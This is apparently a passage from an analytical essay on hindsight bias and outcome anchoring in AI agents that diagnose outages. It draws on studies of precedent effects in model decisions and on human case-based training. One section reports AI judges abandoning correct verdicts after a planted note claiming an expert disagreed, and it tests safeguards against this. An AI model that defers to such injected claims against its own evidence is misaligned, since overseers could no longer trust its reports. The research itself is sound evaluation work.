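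So live information helps most when the scaffold delivers it without being asked, as AI Alert does. But this protection depends on which sources the engineers chose beforehand. If the shop's scaffold collects logs from the release and the database but nothing from the bank, the agent still has to think to check the bank.

### Making the agent check

The simplest remedy is to block every repair until the agent has run a particular check. In the earlier example, this would raise the average result of the agent that copies reported repairs from −4.4 to 9, as long as it acted on what it found. Engineers would not need to retrain the model or find out where its habit came from. But they can only require checks they have thought of, and each check takes time while payments keep failing.

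Most of the Actuation Agent's checks test whether a repair is safe rather than whether it will fix the problem. A dry run might well show that the old software can't read the newer payment records. But if the bank is at fault and the records are compatible, undoing the release could pass all of those checks without fixing anything. AI Operator would detect this only when the alert failed to clear. That may waste only a few minutes in an outage, but waiting to see whether a drug works is a much worse safeguard when a patient has received the wrong one.

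Human approval helps if the approver has other information or looks for it. An approver who sees only a confident diagnosis is in much the same position as someone reading a tidy incident report. Google's approach is better because it shows engineers the agent's reasoning and lets them comment on each step or redirect the investigation. But engineers who get too many requests could start approving repairs without checking them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn of a similar problem in code review, where checking several times as much AI-written code line by line leads to fatigue and rubber-stamping.

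Another safeguard is to make the agent list its hypotheses. Google requires its agents to log the signals they used, the hypotheses they considered, their reasons for choosing an action and how confident they were. Malesevic and Heiser's shorter article, also titled *AI in SRE*, adds that agents must be able to explain which options they rejected.

But an agent can write such a list after settling on an answer, and Riddell and colleagues found that models padded their lists when they had to name three causes. The list would be more useful if the scaffold required it before allowing any repairs and made the agent run one query per cause that could rule it out. If the list included the release, the database and the bank, the agent would have to contact the bank however sure it was about the release. Incident Hypothesis gives engineers a single lead instead, which saves them time but may make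 the other causes easier to forget.

Google may be reducing hindsight in the material its agents learn from, too. One of its systems uses engineers' chat messages, notes and commands to reconstruct what they did during an incident, including the hypotheses they considered at the time. These records follow the outage as it unfolded much more closely than a finished report does, and Google uses them to improve and test its agents. In the nightly tests, a repair counts as correct only if it exactly matches the one experts recorded, so a correct guess earns the same credit as a repair found by investigating. A second model grades the investigation separately, and the weight Google gives each grade could determine whether its agents learn to investigate or to guess.

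### Old cases with their endings attached

Three of the four systems in the table draw on past incidents. Malesevic and Heiser describe another, AI Insights, which continuously reviews known incidents and extracts lessons for the agents. Records of past incidents usually include the cause and the repair, so even a model trained without retrospective accounts would be given plenty of hindsight once deployed.

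*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly recorded outcomes affect a new decision. The study covered refunds, insurance claims and similar requests, not emergencies. A model received a written policy, a request and three past cases, and was told to decide by applying the policy to the facts.

The main experiment used 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine real policies, including the game store Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty. All were close calls. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided each request four times without past cases, approving it some of the time and denying it the rest.

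The three past cases were near-copies of the request with one to five details changed, so that all three clearly deserved approval or all three deserved denial. The researchers then changed the recorded decisions but not the facts. In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed the online mode that the store had advertised. She had bought it 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours, and the policy guaranteed refunds only below 2 hours. DeepSeek approved her request in none of six tries when the three past cases were marked "deny", and in all six when the same cases were marked "approve".

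| Decision recorded on the past cases | Approvals when the past cases deserved approval | Approvals when the past cases deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None shown | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

On average, switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 41.7 percentage points. The increase was 32.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and, on a separate set of invented policies, 30.9 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. Letting DeepSeek reason before answering reduced the effect on the invented policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points.

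The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek saw no decisions, it approved a request 26.2 points less often next to cases that deserved approval than next to cases that deserved denial, perhaps because the request looked weak beside the deserving cases. The gap was about as large for requests that human annotators thought deserved approval as for those they would have denied, so the model wasn't simply correcting itself.

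These two effects partly cancel when the records are correct. DeepSeek approved 44.1% of requests shown alongside three rightly approved cases and 28.7% of those shown alongside three rightly denied ones, a difference of about 15 points. The figure of 41.7 measures only the effect of the recorded decision, so it overstates how much a set of accurate records would shift the model's decisions.

Past decisions have much more influence when the past cases closely resemble the current request. In a separate run, switching the decisions on near-copies moved DeepSeek's approvals by 43 points. Switching them on cases written for a different request under the same policy moved approvals by only 9 points, with a margin of error that reaches zero. Near-copies can affect decisions even when the request isn't a close call. Luna decided 45 of the requests the same way in all six tries without past cases,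 and near-copies still moved those decisions by 27 points. An outage agent would have near-copies to draw on whenever a familiar alert goes off again.

In an outage, though, some of that pull would be justified. The cause of an earlier outage is evidence about the cause of the next one, whereas a past refund is no evidence about whether a new customer meets the rules. If releases caused 80% of earlier outages with the same symptoms, the agent should assign an 80% probability to the release being the cause this time. With the payoffs used before, undoing the release at once would average 4, and checking first would still give 9. A good precedent should affect which check the agent runs first, but this one is far too weak to justify skipping the check.

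Records can also be wrong. Yao and colleagues had a model decide each past case again from its facts before showing it. When they corrupted a quarter of the records at random, using the records as stored shifted decisions about 18 points toward the errors. When the errors were in the cases the search ranked highest, the shift was about 40 points. Rechecking brought it below 10 points in both situations. But the checking models also made mistakes. On the measure the researchers had chosen in advance, which counts those mistakes, rechecking cut the shift by only 31 to 50%, short of their 70% goal.

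When the errors were random, leaving out the recorded decisions worked about as well as rechecking. Leaving them out would be easy to try in incident response. The scaffold could show an agent the symptoms of similar outages and the queries engineers ran, but hold back the causes until the agent had written its own list.

### Do past incidents improve diagnosis?

Old incidents are worth retrieving. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) examined a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service and found that the same causes often recurred within a short time. One type recurred 11 times in 15 days. The alerts could be unhelpful. One reported a failed connection between two servers but did not indicate that the fault lay in the system that looks up network addresses. An agent that had retrieved the previous case would know to check that system.

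*Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) measured the benefit using more than 100,000 production incidents. GPT-4 did 49.7% better with past incidents as examples than without them. It also did 24.8% better, averaged over six metrics, than a GPT-3 model trained on past incidents. The people responsible for the incidents rated GPT-4's answers 43.5% higher for correctness than the GPT-3 model's. This suggests that supplying relevant cases during an incident can help more than training on them, but GPT-4 was already a much stronger model than GPT-3, so comparing the two can't show how much of the gain came from the examples.

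A percentage gain on a metric doesn't measure how many more causes the model got right, either. Google's 10% is more persuasive because it measures how quickly engineers contained real incidents. But Google's suggestions combined past incidents with live data, so we can't tell from the figure how much the past incidents helped.

Averages also hide the outages that matter most here, which look like an old one but have a different cause. If past incidents helped in nine outages out of ten and misled the agent in the tenth, diagnosis would improve on average, but outcome anchoring would still be a real problem. Researchers could measure outcome anchoring by repeating the refund experiment with simulated outages. They would change only the recorded cause of the old incident, keep its other details and the live logs the same, and count the agent's checks before its first repair.

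### Finding the evidence and deferring anyway

Everything so far depends on an agent believing the evidence it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four model judges, which could run code, query databases and open files as they assessed another agent's finished work. The researchers took the majority of three verdicts on each piece of work, then repeated the process with an added note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion.

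The note led judges to reverse up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the model and the type of task. In one case, an agent had moved 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived, both with and without the note, but failed the work when the note was included. Judges reversed about one in ten correct verdicts even after a casual remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work.

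A panel of AI models then classified the reversals. For the two Claude judges, 67 to 75% were cases of "over-trust", in which the judge investigated about as thoroughly as before, reached the right conclusion and then dropped it to agree with the note. These two judges also deferred to the note more often when they had investigated for longer. This suggests that telling an agent to investigate more thoroughly may not help. The longer investigations didn't necessarily make the judges worse, though, because difficult tasks probably take longer and leave more room for doubt.

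Deferring to an expert is often sensible, and the note was true whenever the judge's first verdict was wrong. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the note led the model to reverse 30% of its wrong verdicts and 18% of its right ones, so it gave way more readily when the expert was right. Giving way is harder to defend when the model has already counted all 200 rows.

In the payment outage, a senior engineer's early message that "it's the database again" could have the same effect as the note, and so could a retrieved incident with a confident heading. The size of the effect may not carry over, because judging finished work is a different task from repairing a live system. The note had about half as much influence when the researchers placed it partway through the record of the work instead of in the judge's instructions. A scaffold might therefore do less harm by listing old incidents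 among the other evidence than by putting them at the top of the agent's instructions.

Brown and colleagues also tried four safeguards with Sonnet 4.6.

| Safeguard | Correct verdicts the note overturned | Wrong verdicts the note corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| A warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| A checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
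| Advice drawn from the judge's own past runs | 8% | 13% |
| A second pass that reviews "fail" verdicts | 16% | 29% |

The checklist, which most resembles the required checks described above, did very little. That makes sense if the judges usually had the evidence already. Required checks are meant for an agent that doesn't look at the evidence, so they may do little for one that looks at it and still sides with its colleague.

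The one-line warning worked much better than the judge's warning in Kamin and Rachlinski's drawbridge experiment. But the people who wrote the one-line warning knew which trick the test would use, and it also removed more than half of the useful corrections. An outage agent that discounted everything its colleagues told it could miss anything they know that the logs don't show.

### When live information fails

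Live data can be false as well as missing. During the Three Mile Island accident, a light in the control room suggested that a relief valve had closed, but the valve was stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water. The light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent. For an agent relying on that light, live information would have made it more convincing that the valve was closed. False reports may well be worse than gaps. In *WARBENCH*, conflicting reports lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score much more than the same share of missing information did.

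Connections also tend to fail when they are most needed. In October 2021, a faulty command during maintenance cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and from the internet. The failure also broke many of the internal tools that engineers would normally have used to investigate. An agent that gets its logs, repair guides and human approval over one network can lose all of them at once. Hindsight in the training data should matter most then, because the agent has only its last readings and its training to rely on. Malesevic and Heiser say that AI systems need continuous access to production data to decide correctly, and that continuity plans must cover failures of the AI. One way to apply this is to withdraw an agent's permission to make repairs as soon as its data is more than a few minutes old.

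New kinds of event are the remaining weak point. A search for similar incidents will usually return the closest ones it has, even if none is close. In the refund experiments, the recorded decisions on less similar cases had little influence, which is partly reassuring. But the facts of those cases still shifted approvals by 22 points, so irrelevant precedents aren't harmless. AI Operator hands over problems that fall outside its limits, which works only if the system detects that a problem is new.

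An old case can also look like a perfect match after it has gone out of date. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that AI is speeding up the writing of software so much that dozens of changes may follow a release before anyone notices a fault in it. Undoing the release could then also remove later bug fixes and security patches. An agent might retrieve three accurate reports from a year when software changed more slowly, see that undoing the release worked each time, and choose that repair even though it has since become much riskier.

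## Does learning from past cases harm human experts?

Doctors, army officers, pilots and firefighters all study past cases whose outcomes they know, and many of them become very good in emergencies. If accounts written in hindsight ruined people's judgment, these professions would probably have noticed by now. This answers the simplest version of the worry about AI agents, that learning from cases with known outcomes always harms the learner.

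The evidence is less reassuring about tidy incident reports, because hardly any of it comes from people who only read finished reports. Reading them is the closest human equivalent of training a model on them. The training methods with the best evidence have people discuss their own performance or practise in simulators.

### War stories and debriefings

*Using 'war stories' to train for adaptive performance* (Joung, Hesketh and Neal, 2006) compared two sets of case studies with 59 experienced firefighters who were training for incident command. One group studied cases, based on real events, in which commanders made mistakes with severe consequences. The other studied the same incidents managed without mistakes. The results gave some support to the idea that people learn more from others' errors than from others' successes.

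Both groups studied accounts with endings, so the experiment can't show whether such accounts are better than none. It compared two ways of telling the same incident, and the version with wrong turns seems to have worked better. That fits the suggestion that accounts used to train agents should keep the wrong turns. But the versions with wrong turns also described worse consequences, which may have made them more memorable.

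Fischhoff warns in *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* that dwelling on failures makes people overestimate how common failures are, because people judge frequency partly by how easily examples come to mind. An agent trained mostly on error stories might overestimate how often alarms are serious, much as it would after training on selective reports.

The evidence for debriefings is stronger. In a debriefing, or after-action review, people discuss an exercise or a real job they have just done. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) pooled 46 samples totaling 2,136 people or teams. The effects below are in standard deviations.

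| Debriefings | Samples | Effect on performance | Effect without three outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| After simulated tasks | 40 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| After real work | 6 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| With a facilitator | 34 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Without a facilitator | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An effect of 0.67 puts the average debriefed person or team ahead of about 75% of those who weren't debriefed. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, but their percentages match gains in percentile rank, here from the 50th to the 75th, rather than increases in scores.

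In 29 of the samples, researchers compared people only with their own earlier performance, so practice could explain some of the improvement. But the 17 samples with a separate comparison group had a similar average (0.72, or 0.52 without the outliers). Many of the studies didn't assign people to groups at random. *Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) found that 40 operating-room teams did better in a second simulated crisis after a debriefing, with no detectable difference between debriefings led by an instructor and those the team ran alone. Here too, some of the gain may have come from practice in the first crisis.

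Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's exclusions matter most for AI training. They counted a session as a debriefing only if participants took an active part, discussed a specific event, aimed to improve rather than assign blame, and had more than one source of information. These criteria excluded listening to a coach's advice and keeping a diary, and would also exclude reading another company's incident report. Unlike a model trained on the finished report, people in a debriefing remember at least some of their own confusion and have colleagues who can object when the story becomes too neat.

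### Can a past without surprises teach anything?

Fischhoff argues that hindsight impairs learning by making past events too easy a test of the rules people use to predict future ones. People who underestimate how surprising an event was find little reason to change their rules. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* describes the extreme result as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

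An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose an engineer thinks it equally likely that releases cause 90% or 60% of the payment failures that follow them. She then experiences ten such failures, six of them caused by the release. By Bayes' rule, she should now give the 90% figure about a 4% chance of being the right one. If two of the four exceptions seem so obvious in hindsight that she leaves them out, she will give it about a 42% chance. If she leaves out all four, she will give it about a 92% chance.

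Fischhoff also warns that an analyst with enough possible causes to choose from can explain any set of past events as closely as she likes, but that the explanation will fail on new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting. Fischhoff compares it to a suit cut so exactly for a man in one pose that it no longer fits when the man breathes out. An incident report that gives a reason for every detail of an outage carries the same risk.

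Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) take a more favourable view of hindsight bias in *Hindsight bias: a by-product of knowledge updating?* They propose that people who learn an outcome update what they know about the subject. If they later can't recall their original judgment, they reconstruct it from the updated knowledge, so the reconstruction is closer to the truth than the original was. The model accounts for about 75% of cases, and helping people recall what they originally knew reduces the bias.

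If this is right, an engineer who wrongly believes that she suspected the release all along may still have become better at spotting bad releases. But she loses an accurate record of how often she was wrong, which she needs to decide when a check is worthwhile. The two views are therefore compatible, because learning from outcomes could improve her first guess and still leave her too sure of it.

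People can forget some of their own wrong guesses within minutes. In *I would not have done that* (2026), Sawa, Cremer and colleagues had 300 people search a grid for hidden black squares. About two minutes after the first round, they offered participants a bonus for repeating their guesses from that round, including the wrong ones. On average, participants had touched 13.8 wrong squares in the first round but touched only 8.6 when repeating it. Many realized they had left some out, but even those who thought they had matched the original number were about five short.

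Leaving out a mistake also meant less clicking in that game, so the researchers designed another in which remembering a failure took no more effort than remembering a success. The gap was smaller there. People correctly recalled 70% of their successful choices and 63% of their unsuccessful ones.

### Does the bias lead to worse decisions?

Most studies of hindsight bias measure how people judge the past, and few measure what they decide next. Roese and Vohs cite Bukszar and Connolly (1988) on hindsight bias in managers' choices. The clearest evidence of harm comes from an economics experiment in *Never underestimate your opponent* (Danz, 2020). Participants chose between a fixed payment for each task they completed and a tournament against others. Before choosing, they saw how some of their competitors had done on earlier tasks. Some participants also received after-the-fact information about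 those tasks.

That information raised the value people placed on entering the tournament by 19%. The extra entrants were poor performers who should have stayed out. Danz's explanation is that people with hindsight overestimate what others could have known, so they underestimate their competitors' performance. Someone who reads the cause of an outage in the first line of a report could similarly conclude that the engineers were slow and that she would have done better. An agent making the equivalent mistake would attempt a repair that it should hand over to a human.

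The evidence from finance is weaker. Biais and Weber (2009), in *Hindsight Bias, Risk Perception, and Investment Performance*, found that hindsight bias led 66 students to underestimate how much prices move. Among 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, the more biased ones performed worse. This correlation held after the researchers controlled for experience and overconfidence, but some other weakness could have caused both the bias and the poor performance.

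In emergency medicine, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias in acute unplanned medical care* (2024) concludes that these biases affect both clinical decisions and judgments of past cases. The doctors read short hypothetical cases rather than treating patients. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* (2026) warns that if an animal recovers by chance after a treatment, the vet may credit the treatment and give it to the next animal with similar signs. The paper is a teaching review and doesn't measure how often this happens.

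Experience may reduce hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and found a small average effect (a correlation of 0.17), which varied with people's familiarity with the task. Hertwig, Fanselow and Hoffrage (2003) summarize the pattern as less bias in people with more experience. But Goodwin describes a study of entrepreneurs in which having founded earlier start-ups made no apparent difference to hindsight bias, although more education was associated with less of it. Experience may not help much if people misremember what they expected.

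### How professions put the uncertainty back

Teachers in several professions have found ways to use old cases without revealing the outcome in advance. In 1910, Massachusetts General Hospital introduced conferences at which a doctor reasoned aloud through an unfamiliar case in front of an audience. *Preclinical curriculum of prospective case-based teaching with faculty- and student-blinded approach* (Waliany, Caceres et al., 2019) reports that such conferences have become less common, partly because of the pressure on the doctor to reach the right diagnosis. In most case-based teaching today, only the teacher knows the diagnosis, and the teacher may steer students away from wrong ones.

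Waliany and colleagues ran a course at Stanford in which the doctor leading the discussion didn't know the answer either. A facilitator revealed each case in the order the treating doctor had learned about it, usually over several visits. Three of the 15 doctors they invited declined, one out of reluctance to discuss a case without seeing it first.

The design is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. In 2016, the researchers surveyed 29 students who took the course and 35 who didn't, using 14 questions about their own skills. First-year participants reported significantly more improvement than non-participants on three questions, and second-year participants did on one. With 28 comparisons, one or two such results would be likely by chance. The survey also measured how well students thought they understood clinical reasoning rather than how often they made the right diagnosis.

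Armies have long used the "staff ride", in which officers travel to an old battlefield and work out what was happening when commanders made each decision. Fire Engineering's *Learning the Lessons* recommends the same exercise for fires that killed firefighters. The class would take a virtual drive along the crew's route and learn where the hydrants were. Roese and Vohs warn that new ways of visualizing data may make hindsight bias worse. A virtual drive could do that if it showed the class a hazard that the crew couldn't see.

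Simulator drills go further, because trainees have to act before they know how the exercise will end. Pilots practise engine failures this way. But hindsight can still bias the debriefing. Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, warn that instructors, who know how the scenario ends, may offer causes that the evidence doesn't support. In one of their examples, a trainee fails to start chest compressions on a patient without a pulse. The instructor assumes that the trainee doesn't know the guideline and explains it. But the trainee may have felt a pulse because the simulator malfunctioned. The instructor would have to ask what the trainee noticed to find out.

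Fischhoff recommends that people who can't avoid knowing the ending try to convince themselves that things could have turned out differently. Roese and Vohs report that considering other causes reduces hindsight bias. Fischhoff doubts that this is enough and suggests going back to records from the time, such as the messages that reached the commanders at Pearl Harbor before the attack. He also mentions Douglas Freeman, who presumably knew who won the American Civil War but tried to avoid knowing about later events while writing about each period of Robert E. Lee's life.

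Regular reviews can also help correct for selective reporting. NWCG's *Developing a Learning Organization*, guidance for American wildland fire crews, recommends frequent after-action reviews and that leaders look for the causes of successes as well as failures. A crew that follows this advice will discuss many fires that never became disasters, which rarely get a long written report.

### When does experience produce good judgment?

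Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when people should trust an expert's intuition. They expected to disagree, because Klein had spent much of his career studying skilled professionals and Kahneman much of his studying errors. But they agreed on two conditions. The situation must contain cues that reliably indicate what is happening or about to happen, and the person must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues.

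Fire commanders often meet both conditions. Klein and his colleagues found that commanders usually thought of only one course of action, which came to mind because the fire resembled earlier ones. They then imagined carrying it out, and changed or abandoned it if they foresaw a problem. This was a quick check on the plan, though an observer could mistake the process for premature commitment. An incident report would probably record what the commander did but not what she imagined first, so a model trained on such reports could learn to act quickly without checking its plan.

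Past cases can also teach people which cues to look for. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could sometimes tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific past cases and identified the cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A follow-up study confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses. Hindsight was useful here because knowing the outcome helped researchers find signs that had been visible beforehand.

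Experience is much less useful when the cues are poor. Kahneman and Klein cite Tetlock's long study of political experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Cues can also mislead, as in a story they retell about an early-twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands in between, so he gave them the disease. An agent could make a similar mistake if it suspected that the payment records were damaged, corrupted them while trying to repair them, and then took the corruption as proof.

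Confidence is a poor way to tell good intuitions from bad ones. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on the consistency of the information rather than its quality, so people can be very sure of a judgment based on flimsy, repetitive evidence. If the same applies to readers of incident reports, a report in which every detail points to the release will make them more confident than the evidence justifies.

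Experts can also be skilled at one part of their job and not at another. A firefighter experienced in house fires may have no reliable intuition about a skyscraper whose heat shielding is unexpectedly damaged. Part of expertise is noticing that a situation is new. Fischhoff describes studies of surprise attacks in which the victims had followed their own rules well but misjudged what kind of conflict they were in, so following the rules better made things worse.

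Using any of this as evidence that case study works is problematic because researchers usually identify expert commanders by their reputation among colleagues and their record of successful outcomes. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a colleague saying that a fire wouldn't have spread as far if another captain had been there. Hindsight bias and outcome bias can both distort such judgments, so the professions may be somewhat worse at handling emergencies than they believe.

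### What carries over to models?

The human evidence makes it implausible that learning from cases with known endings is enough to prevent a learner from becoming good in emergencies. We can't infer from it how much tidy reports distort a model's decisions, because successful professionals also learn from many other things. Of the studies here, only the small experiment with firefighters compared experts who had learned from tidy accounts with equally experienced ones who had learned from untidy accounts of the same events.

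A model can train on far more incident reports than any engineer could read. Kahneman and Klein cite an estimate that chess masters learn to recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and this takes them about a decade. But however many reports a model trains on, it can't learn a cue that the reports leave out. An engineer also learns from ordinary shifts, on which most alarms turn out to be harmless. Unless developers include logs from ordinary days, a model may have little to correct the impression from the reports that alarms usually signal real trouble.

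The way models train could also help them. A model predicts each word before it gets the actual one, so any text works a little like a case revealed in stages. When the text is a log, the model has to predict what engineers will find before they find it. A report that names the cause in its first line doesn't require the model to predict the cause from the evidence, and a tidy timeline, as discussed earlier, may not help either.

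People and models also use examples differently. In *An examination of learning processes during critical incident training*, Neal, Godley and colleagues distinguish between trainees who learn a general rule from past incidents and those who rely on remembered examples. Relying on examples makes outcome anchoring more likely. Near-copies strongly swayed models in the refund experiments, so a model that can retrieve thousands of old outages may need more protection from anchoring than an engineer who remembers a dozen.

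Models can probably practise more easily than human experts, at least where good simulators exist. An agent can go through thousands of simulated outages, get a score after each one, and do no damage when it is wrong. But Kahneman and Klein's first condition still applies, so if the simulator's warning signs don't match the real system's, the agent will develop intuitions that work only in the simulator. A trainee doctor also treats real patients, supervised by someone who can step in and explain mistakes. Requiring human approval can likewise stop an agent's bad repair, but the model learns from the correction only if developers use it in later training.

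The memory of having been wrong, another supposed safeguard for people, may not protect them very well, since participants in Sawa and colleagues' study quickly lost track of their mistakes. A model's training needn't depend on such a memory, because a scaffold can save the agent's diagnosis and its stated probability before anyone knows the cause, and developers can later score every prediction. Developers should be careful about letting the agent write its own lessons from its failures, since some models in Nakayashiki's experiment gave up a good tool after doing so.

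Finally, a fire service has many commanders with different experience, so if one has learned the wrong lesson from a famous fire, another may object. If a company runs a hundred copies of one agent and uses another copy to review their repairs, all of them could have learned the same wrong lesson.
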